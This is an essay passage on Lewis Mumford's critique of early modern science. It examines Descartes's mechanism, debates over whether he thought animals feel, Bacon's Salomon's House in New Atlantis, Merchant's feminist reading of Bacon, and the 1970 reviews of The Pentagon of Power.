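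Mumford located purpose inside the organism. Johns (2006), in *Leviathan and Automaton*, quotes his 1934 statement that the physical basis of life is "internally teleological", or directed towards its own ends. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of biology, fully developed the argument that machines serve the ends of the people who make them. Canguilhem (1952), in *Machine and Organism*, says that Descartes "removed teleology from life, but in appearance only", because he moved all of it to the moment when God builds the machine. Canguilhem adds that Descartes's God makes this machine, which Descartes also calls a statue, to resemble us. The living body is therefore the model for the machine that is supposed to explain it.

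Descartes would not have been embarrassed by the first point, since he openly gave God a role. In his *Meditations* (1641) he observed that a badly made clock obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one. He wanted to keep purposes out of physics but not out of creation. In Part V of the *Discourse*, he described how stars, tides and mountains could form out of chaos without a plan. When he came to animals, he admitted that he did not know enough to explain their formation in this way, so he assumed that God had formed the body complete.

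Descartes later claimed that anyone who knew an animal's seed well enough could deduce the shape of every part of its body. Canguilhem thinks embryology refuted this. The German biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg, and each grew into a complete larva, which the halves of a clock could not do. But biologists now explain this recovery largely by chemical signals between cells, so the experiment is evidence against the clockwork model, not against physical explanations of life. A reviewer of Mumford's *The Culture of Cities* in Partisan Review (1938) had already said that biology had grown largely by applying physics and chemistry to organisms.

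Charles Darwin's theory weakens the argument further. Natural selection explains how hearts came to suit their work without a designer, so a biologist can call the heart a pump without implying that someone made it. The objection is therefore strongest against people like La Mettrie, who wrote a century before Darwin and described the body as a machine but saw no need for a maker.

Canguilhem is also an awkward ally for Mumford, because he finds more purpose in machines than in organisms. An organ can often do several jobs, whereas a machine does only the one its designer gave it. Canguilhem describes an experiment in which a rabbit's placenta was moved out of the womb, attached itself to the intestine and came to term there. He saw life as improvisation, while Mumford thought it purposive throughout.

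### Whether animals feel

Mumford thought Descartes's account of animals anticipated the modern age, as the philosopher A. Boyce Gibson had before him. In 1932 Gibson called the doctrine "a grim foretaste of a mechanically minded age". In *A Brute to the Brutes?*, Cottingham (1978) quotes this as an example of the standard view, that Descartes thought a whimpering dog feels nothing, and argues that Descartes never plainly said so.

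Cottingham separates seven claims: that animals are machines, that they are automata, that they do not think, and that they have no language, no self-consciousness, no consciousness and no feeling at all. He thinks Descartes held the first five, was muddled about the sixth and did not hold the last. An automaton was just a thing that moves itself, and Leibniz called the human soul a spiritual automaton. The best evidence that Descartes did not deny animals feeling is his letter of 5 February 1649 to the English philosopher Henry More. In it, he says that horses and dogs communicate "natural impulses of anger, fear, hunger", and that he denies animals thought but not sensation, "in so far as it depends on a bodily organ".

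That last condition may cancel most of the sentence's concession. Descartes divided the created world into thinking things and extended things, and a dog, having no mind, is only an extended thing. Its hunger would then be an unfelt movement in its body. Cottingham admits the problem and attributes it to "a certain fuzziness" in Descartes about consciousness. The *Treatise on Man* makes the harsher reading more plausible. There, a violent pull that breaks the threads of a nerve gives the soul occasion to feel pain, and a dog has these threads but no such soul.

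Harrison (1992), in *Descartes on Animals*, supports Cottingham's reading with a different kind of evidence. Nearly every seventeenth-century defender of the "Cartesian" view that animals feel no pain mentioned that it clears God of blame for making innocent creatures suffer, but Descartes did not. Other scholars still hold the standard view that Descartes believed animals feel no pain. The fact that he cut open live animals doesn't settle the matter, since Harvey did so too and believed that they had souls.

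Mumford's complaint does not depend on the full standard view, however. Canguilhem points out that, in the same letter to More, Descartes recommends his opinion because it frees people from any suspicion of crime when they eat or kill animals. Canguilhem compares this to Aristotle's defence of slavery and concludes that people can make themselves masters of nature only by denying that it has purposes of its own. This is very close to Mumford's complaint, which applies even if Descartes believed that dogs feel hunger and fear.

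### One architect

Mumford calls Descartes's outlook "baroque absolutism", and his phrase about a single mind recalls Part II of the *Discourse*. There, Descartes remembers sitting alone in a heated room in Germany one winter's day, when he was a soldier, and thinking that one person's work is often better than the work of many. He observes that old towns that grew from villages have crooked streets, while an engineer can lay out a regular town on level ground. He also thinks that peoples who made their laws piecemeal, as crimes and quarrels forced them to, are less well governed than those who followed a wise lawgiver from the start. In his view, Sparta prospered because one man had devised all its laws to the same end, although some of them were strange and even immoral.

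In Mumford's account of absolutism, kings overrode feudal obligations and the freedoms of towns, and their personal sovereignty later became the impersonal sovereignty of the State. A town drawn by one engineer fits that history well, and Descartes's April 1630 letter to Mersenne fits it even better. In the letter, Descartes says that God lays down the laws of nature as a king lays down laws in his kingdom.

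But on the next page of the *Discourse* Descartes refuses to apply the lesson to politics. He says that nobody demolishes a whole city just to make the streets more beautiful, and that a private person has no business redesigning a state. He argues that public institutions are hard to rebuild once they have fallen, and that custom softens their faults. He compares them to a winding mountain road, worn so smooth by use that it is better to follow it than to climb straight over the rocks. He meant to rebuild only his own opinions. The winding road is a good image of the slow, unplanned growth that Mumford admired in medieval towns. Descartes was no democrat, and in Part VI he leaves the reform of morals to sovereigns and prophets, but he was not offering kings a method.

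Schall (1962), in *Cartesianism and Political Theory*, warns of special difficulties in writing about Descartes's political theory, an obvious one being that he never wrote a treatise on politics. Descartes also lived for some twenty years in the Dutch Republic, which had no king, and in 1671 Louis XIV had the University of Paris forbid the teaching of Descartes's philosophy. The 1938 reviewer in Partisan Review complained that Mumford relied on "merely verbal correlations" to hold his idea of the baroque together. Mumford's link between "absolute order" in a philosopher's mind and "absolute" monarchy looks like another such correlation.

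Canguilhem's reading of Descartes's physiology also counts against the comparison. In a late work on the human body, Descartes wrote that the soul can't move a limb unless the organs are already in the right state. Canguilhem takes him to mean that the organs drive one another like cogwheels, and that the soul does not command the body as a king commands his subjects. Mumford could have answered that control has only moved to the designer, who built it in beforehand. That answer would fit his modern megamachine, which needs fewer open commands, better than it fits Louis XIV.

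A social cause is harder to establish. Canguilhem reports Franz Borkenau's theory that the mechanical philosophy reflected the new division of labour in seventeenth-century workshops, and Henryk Grossmann's reply that Leonardo da Vinci and the Italian bankers came too early to have been influenced by it. Canguilhem thinks that Descartes based his philosophy on machines he knew, such as clocks and water mills, and that the connection between this philosophy and economic and political change remains obscure.

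### Masters and possessors

In Part VI, Descartes hopes for a practical philosophy that would let us understand fire, water, air and the stars as distinctly as we understand the crafts of our artisans. We could then become, "as it were, the masters and possessors of nature". The phrase sounds like Bacon's programme of power over nature. Richard Kennington, in *Descartes and the Mastery of Nature* (1978), points out that Descartes never uses it or anything similar elsewhere in his writings.

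Descartes wants mastery of nature mainly to preserve health, which he calls the foundation of all other goods in this life, though he also mentions devices that would let us enjoy the fruits of the earth without effort. He thinks medicine might free us from countless illnesses of body and mind, and perhaps from the infirmities of old age. It might even make people wiser, because the mind depends so much on the state of the body. Merrill (2008), in *Masters and Possessors of Nature*, therefore treats medicine as the ultimate instrument of the project. The wish to cure old age is ambitious, but it is far from a wish for conquest.

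Descartes is closer to the man Mumford describes when he discusses how to organise the research. He invites other people to contribute experiments, so that each generation can begin where the last one stopped. A few pages later, though, he decides that volunteers waste one's time with questions and compliments, and that the only useful helpers are paid workmen who do exactly what he tells them, which would put a whole laboratory under the direction of one mind.

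### The need for a villain

Historians have become wary of blaming Descartes for the ills of the modern world. In *Against the Self-Images of the New Age*, John Hedley Brooke and Geoffrey Cantor criticize the version of this story in Fritjof Capra's best-seller *The Tao of Physics*, where Descartes's separation of mind from matter leads to ecological crisis, alienation and even the splitting of society into hostile groups. They object that Capra allows only two ways of doing science, the mechanistic and the holistic, and then projects this contrast onto the past. They also note that admirers and enemies of science tell much the same story about the seventeenth century and disagree only about whether the change was good.

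Mumford knew far more history than Capra, and his page on Descartes is about machines and control rather than the split between mind and matter. But he also sorts the past into two pictures of the world, and says that Descartes set a fashion that prevailed "with increasing success for the next three centuries". Vaccari (2012) gives this some support in *Dissolving Nature*, which traces the blurring of the line between organism and machine to Descartes's biology.

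The success was uneven, though. In 1665, the year after the *Treatise on Man* came out in French, the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno told an audience in Paris that Descartes had described a man of his own making rather than the one anatomists know. A century later, the physicians at Montpellier, one of Europe's leading medical schools, were teaching that living bodies have powers that no machine has.

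## Bacon's "New Atlantis" as a technocratic utopia

Descartes wanted paid workmen who would do exactly what he told them, while Francis Bacon (1561–1626) imagined a larger staff. Bacon was Lord Chancellor of England until 1621, when Parliament removed him for taking bribes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon*, he spent his remaining years on the reform of learning and on plans for a community of researchers working for the "use and benefit of men". He described such a community in an unfinished story, "New Atlantis", which his chaplain William Rawley published in 1627.

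### Salomon's House

In *The New Atlantis*, Bacon brings fifty-one lost sailors to Bensalem, an unknown island in the Pacific whose people are Christian, generous and honest. One official turns down a tip because he will not be "twice paid" for the same work. Bacon had lost his own post over payments of this kind. Near the end, a Father of Salomon's House, the island's research institution, tells the narrator its aim. The fellows seek "the knowledge of causes, and secret motions of things", and want to extend human empire to "the effecting of all things possible".

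Most of the Father's speech is about equipment. The fellows have caves 600 fathoms deep, where they make artificial metals and some hermits live to a great age. They watch the weather from towers half a mile high. They turn salt water into fresh, make trees fruit out of season and breed new kinds of animals. They try poisons and surgery on beasts and birds to learn "what may be wrought upon the body of man". They have boats that go under water, "some degrees of flying in the air" and guns more violent than any in Europe.

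Little in *New Atlantis* resembles the mechanical world picture. Galileo had recently argued that tastes and smells exist in the perceiver rather than in objects, while Bacon gives them their own laboratory. Bacon mentions mathematics in only one sentence, about a house full of well-made instruments. In *Sylva Sylvarum*, the book to which Rawley attached the story, he wrote that all bodies have a kind of perception. He also rejected Copernicus's astronomy, so he does not support Mumford's argument about the Sun God. He belongs in Mumford's broader argument because of how he organised research, not because of his views on matter.

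Thirty-six fellows do the work:

| Fellows | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants of Light | 12 | Sail abroad under false nationalities and bring back books and reports of experiments |
| Depredators | 3 | Collect experiments from books |
| Mystery-men | 3 | Collect experiments from the crafts and liberal sciences |
| Pioneers or Miners | 3 | Try new experiments of their own choosing |
| Compilers | 3 | Arrange the results in tables |
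| Dowry-men or Benefactors | 3 | Look for practical uses and explanations |
| Lamps | 3 | Direct further experiments that go deeper into nature |
| Inoculators | 3 | Carry out those experiments and report on them |
| Interpreters of Nature | 3 | Turn the discoveries into general principles |

Bacon divides the work by stage of research, not by subject, such as chemistry or botany. A third of the fellows are in effect industrial spies. Only six do experiments, and three of those six carry out experiments designed by others. This arrangement comes close to a machine in Mumford's sense, but the fellows help direct the work, because those called Lamps choose new experiments only after "divers meetings and consults of our whole number".

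The fellows also meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and nobody in the story can overrule them. They all swear an oath to conceal the rest, though they sometimes reveal some of these to the state. They tour the main cities to announce whatever useful inventions they think fit, and to warn people of coming plagues, storms and shortages.

The speech leaves out how the fellows reason from experiments to principles, although Bacon had written a book on the subject. *The Imperial Laboratory* (Kendrick, 2003) calls this method arguably the greatest of Bensalem's many secrets.

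### The utopia of means

Mumford was dismissive of Salomon's House in his first book, *The Story of Utopias* (1922). He writes that Bacon has a "hugely overrated reputation" as a philosopher of science, and that a six-year-old might describe a visit to the Rockefeller Foundation much as Bacon describes Salomon's House. He also claims that the German writer Johann Valentin Andreae had anticipated most of Bacon's ideas. This is unfair, because Bacon had already proposed a library, a garden and a laboratory for the study of nature in a speech he wrote for the Christmas revels at Gray's Inn in 1594, and Andreae did not publish *Christianopolis* until 1619.

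Even so, Mumford gave Bacon credit for grasping "some of the fundamentals of scientific research", and compared Salomon's House to the United States Bureau of Standards. The comparison is a good one. Joseph Glanvill, an early fellow of the Royal Society, called the House a prophetic scheme of the Society. But Charles II gave the Society a charter but no money, and its members mostly followed their own interests. Large research teams with salaries, specialised jobs and official secrets became common only in the twentieth century. Bacon's forecast was impressive, but the long delay makes it harder to show that his story brought such teams about.

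Mumford's main complaint in 1922 was that Bacon and Campanella had opened the way to a "utopia of means". Unlike Plato and Thomas More, who had asked what people should aim for, they took the aims for granted and asked how people could do more. As a result, Mumford wrote, the West has more than enough knowledge and power but does not know what to do with them. Bacon's text supports him. The fellows make both medicines and cannons, and their goal of "the effecting of all things possible" gives them no reason to put medicines first.

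Thirty years later the atomic bomb had made the complaint more urgent. The blog post *Lewis Mumford* (2019) quotes *Art and Technics* (1952), in which Mumford says that Bacon turned his back on religion, philosophy and art, with only "a few expiatory gestures of piety". He adds that neither Bacon nor his followers foresaw that mastery of the physical world might one day threaten the human race. In *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford cast the wartime American president as the king of the modern megamachine and a "secret enclave of scientists" as its priesthood. Bacon's college of researchers, who work under oath, looks very much like an early design for that priesthood.

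Oddly, Mumford left the best evidence for this out of his 1922 chapter. He did not mention the oath of secrecy, and his list of the fellows adds up to thirty-three because he omitted the Inoculators, who carry out other people's orders and are the most machine-like people in the House.

Mumford was wrong, however, to think that Bacon foresaw no danger. In *The Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609), Bacon used Daedalus, the craftsman who built the labyrinth, to represent mechanical skill, and wrote that guns and poisons are crueller than the Minotaur. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he answered the objection that people might misuse the arts and sciences. He said the same was true of every earthly good, such as strength or wealth, and that sound reason and true religion would govern how people use their power over nature.

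This answers Mumford's question about control only weakly, since Bacon doesn't say who would govern. The oath of secrecy is more practical because it at least lets the fellows keep a dangerous discovery to themselves. Bacon never says what they conceal or why.

### Charity and the state

Bacon's defenders put more weight on his religion. Farrington (1964), in *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, admits that the technological revolution has left people "in great disorder" spiritually, but sees hope in combining scientific technology with Christian charity, which the ancient world lacked. Bacon's writings offer much support for this reading. In the preface to *The Great Instauration* (1620), he asks people to seek knowledge for the benefit of life and to govern it in charity, and recalls that the angels fell through lust for power. In *New Atlantis*, the fellows pray daily that God will turn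 their work to "good and holy uses", and the islanders nurse the sick sailors at public expense.

In Bensalem, even religion depends on expert opinion. The islanders converted when a pillar of light appeared over the sea with a copy of the Bible. A fellow of Salomon's House, in one of the boats that rowed out to see it, declared that he and his colleagues could tell true miracles from works of nature and from impostures, and certified this one as genuine.

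The House's relation to the government is less clear. An ancient king founded it, and the present king sends a charter of privileges to any man with thirty living descendants, but he never appears or meets the fellows. Rawley explained that Bacon had meant to add "a frame of Laws" for the best kind of commonwealth. According to the Francis Bacon Research Trust's *Francis Bacon's New Atlantis* (2020), Bacon left the work unfinished because he thought it more important to start collecting examples for his natural history. Mumford's complaint that Bacon never said who would control the research is therefore fair to the text, but less fair to Bacon, who had planned to deal with the matter and put it off.

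The gap has let readers disagree about who serves whom. According to the journal *The New Atlantis*, the political theorist Howard B. White thought that Bacon glorified the power of science to serve a secular state. White set this out in *Peace among the Willows* (1968), the first book-length study of the story. His reading is hard to reconcile with the oath, which allows the scientists to keep secrets from the state.

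If technocracy means rule by technical experts, Bensalem is only partly a technocracy. The fellows control what people know, but Bacon never shows them making laws or collecting taxes. They do have enormous prestige. When one of the Fathers rides into the city, he blesses the crowd in silence, and the people line the street in better order than an army. First Things' *Bacon's Program* quotes a scholar's view that Bacon treated science as a moral good in itself, without clearly understanding the technocratic culture behind that hope. The street scene supports this view, because Bacon seems simply to admire it.

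### Vexing nature

Ten years after *The Pentagon of Power*, the American historian of science Carolyn Merchant gave a similar account of the seventeenth century that included women. In *The Death of Nature*, Merchant (1980) argues that the image of a living, female earth gave way to a mechanical view of nature as dead and passive, "to be dominated and controlled by humans". The people she thanks include Theodore Roszak, whom Holton had grouped with Mumford as a "new Dionysian".

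Merchant gave Bacon a large share of the blame. She thought his language about nature strongly suggested the interrogation of witches and the devices used to torture them. Bacon wrote of hounding nature in her wanderings, and said that nature gives up her secrets more readily under the "vexations of art" than when left alone. As attorney general, he also helped interrogate the clergyman Edmund Peacham under torture in 1615.

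Peter Pesic, who writes on the history of physics, answered in the journal *Isis* in 1999 that Bacon's model for studying nature was wrestling. In the Greek myth, Menelaus has to hold on to the sea god Proteus through his changes into a lion, a snake and running water before the god will tell him the truth. Bacon took Proteus to stand for matter. On Pesic's reading, the struggle tests the wrestler as much as the god and does the god no harm. The well-known phrase about putting nature on the rack comes from Leibniz, who was praising Bacon in 1696. Brian Vickers, a scholar of Renaissance literature and an editor of Bacon, was harsher, accusing Merchant in 2008 of taking ordinary words for hunting and legal inquiry out of context. Merchant replied that Bacon plainly wanted to constrain nature by force, whatever word he used.

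Pesic and Vickers seem to be right about the words. "Inquisition" could mean any inquiry, and Bacon also wrote that we command nature only by obeying her. But for either side, the treatment of animals in Salomon's House is better evidence than metaphors. In its parks, the fellows poison animals, dwarf them, make them barren and keep them alive after removing organs that Europeans think vital. The Father describes this with pride and does not mention the animals' pain. Even without the witch trials, this passage supports the charge that Bacon treated living things as material for human use. Yet the fellows control nature by breeding and grafting, as farmers do, and the animals are not clockwork. Mumford's contrast between an organic picture and a mechanical one therefore does not explain the cruelty, because people can dominate what they know to be alive.

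### The quarrel of 1970

Few of the people who judged Mumford's book when it came out were historians of science. The critic in The New York Review of Books was a historian, but wrote mainly about economies and societies. Carroll Quigley, who reviewed it for a Washington newspaper, taught history at Georgetown University. Joshua Lederberg was a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who wrote a newspaper column, and Davis edited a physics magazine. Holton, who joined the debate later in the decade, did work on the history of science. Most of the debate was about whether modern science had been a mistake, which a specialist in the seventeenth century cannot settle alone.

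The New York Review of Books critic found the idea "not implausible" for technology. He thought that industrial techniques before the mid-nineteenth century were seldom more advanced than what people already knew in the sixteenth. His charge of historical nonsense was about science. He reminded readers of a chain of famines from India to Spain in 1867–70 that history books hardly mention. He argued that people can worry about having too much technology only because they no longer worry about having enough to eat.

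Bacon would have agreed, since his fellows improve soils, invent nourishing drinks and give warning of scarcity. But the argument shows only that people needed what science later gave them, not that these benefits had to come with a belief that colours are unreal or that bodies are clocks. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 saved a great many lives and owed nothing to mathematical physics. The famines of 1867–70 happened in an age of railways and steamships, so hunger did not disappear as soon as the technology to relieve it existed. That fits the reviewer's other main claim, that the solutions are social.

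*Two Conflicting Views of the Same Society* (Quigley, 1970) was friendlier. Quigley agreed with much of what Mumford wrote about recent centuries and regretted that most historians would ignore it. But he thought history should describe how people lived in a different past, and should not be "a lawyer's brief indicting the present". This objection fits Mumford's 1952 passage on Bacon, which includes the optimism but omits Daedalus. Quigley also complained that Mumford said little about causes such as tax laws, secretive corporations and how money flows through the economy. The Review of Politics titled its review *Mumford But Not Vintage* (1972).

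Mumford's harshest critic, writing in the New York Review of Books, largely agreed with him about the social sciences. He mocked the development economists of the 1950s for writing cookery books in which a poor country had only to mix ingredients A to N and stir to produce growth. He compared economists to the preachers whom governments once hired to bless decisions already made. He worried most about policymakers who really believe they can solve social problems the way engineers build bridges.

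But he would not blame scientists for what societies do with their discoveries. He wrote that this was like blaming individual farmers for deepening the Great Slump by continuing to sell their crops. Scientists could strike against particular projects, such as biological weapons, and perhaps they should. A general strike would not work, because even the most abstract research may turn out to be useful, as Mumford himself had said. The comparison with farmers is imperfect, because a single wheat farmer has no influence on the price of wheat, while the few hundred physicists who understood the atomic bomb in 1943 were hard to replace.

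Mumford had these physicists in mind too. In *Even Scientists Can't Halt Power Shovels*, a Washington Post column of 28 November, Lederberg (1970) responded to Mumford's complaint that those who argued against bombing Hiroshima had stopped short of "a general strike of scientists and technicians". Lederberg asked whether scientists alone should control such decisions, and what would have happened if their coup had failed or, worse, if a "scientific junta" had succeeded. He added that Mumford had overlooked the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and whom the government punished for showing too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb.

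The oath in Salomon's House would permit a strike to keep a weapon from the government. Mumford could consistently dislike a secret priesthood of scientists and still wish that they had disobeyed their government. But somebody also has to check the power to withhold a weapon. Mumford's own proposal was for people to change their minds. He wrote that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open automatically once people chose to walk out, which the critic in The New York Review of Books found unconvincing even as rhetoric.

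Lederberg's proposals were less exciting but more useful. He wanted several permanent institutions to assess new technologies before society commits itself to them, and law firms that could sue on behalf of the public. He also suggested that every university research contract with a practical goal include a tithe for independent criticism, even if the sponsor disliked the results. Bacon left out rules of this kind when he abandoned his "frame of Laws". Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995.
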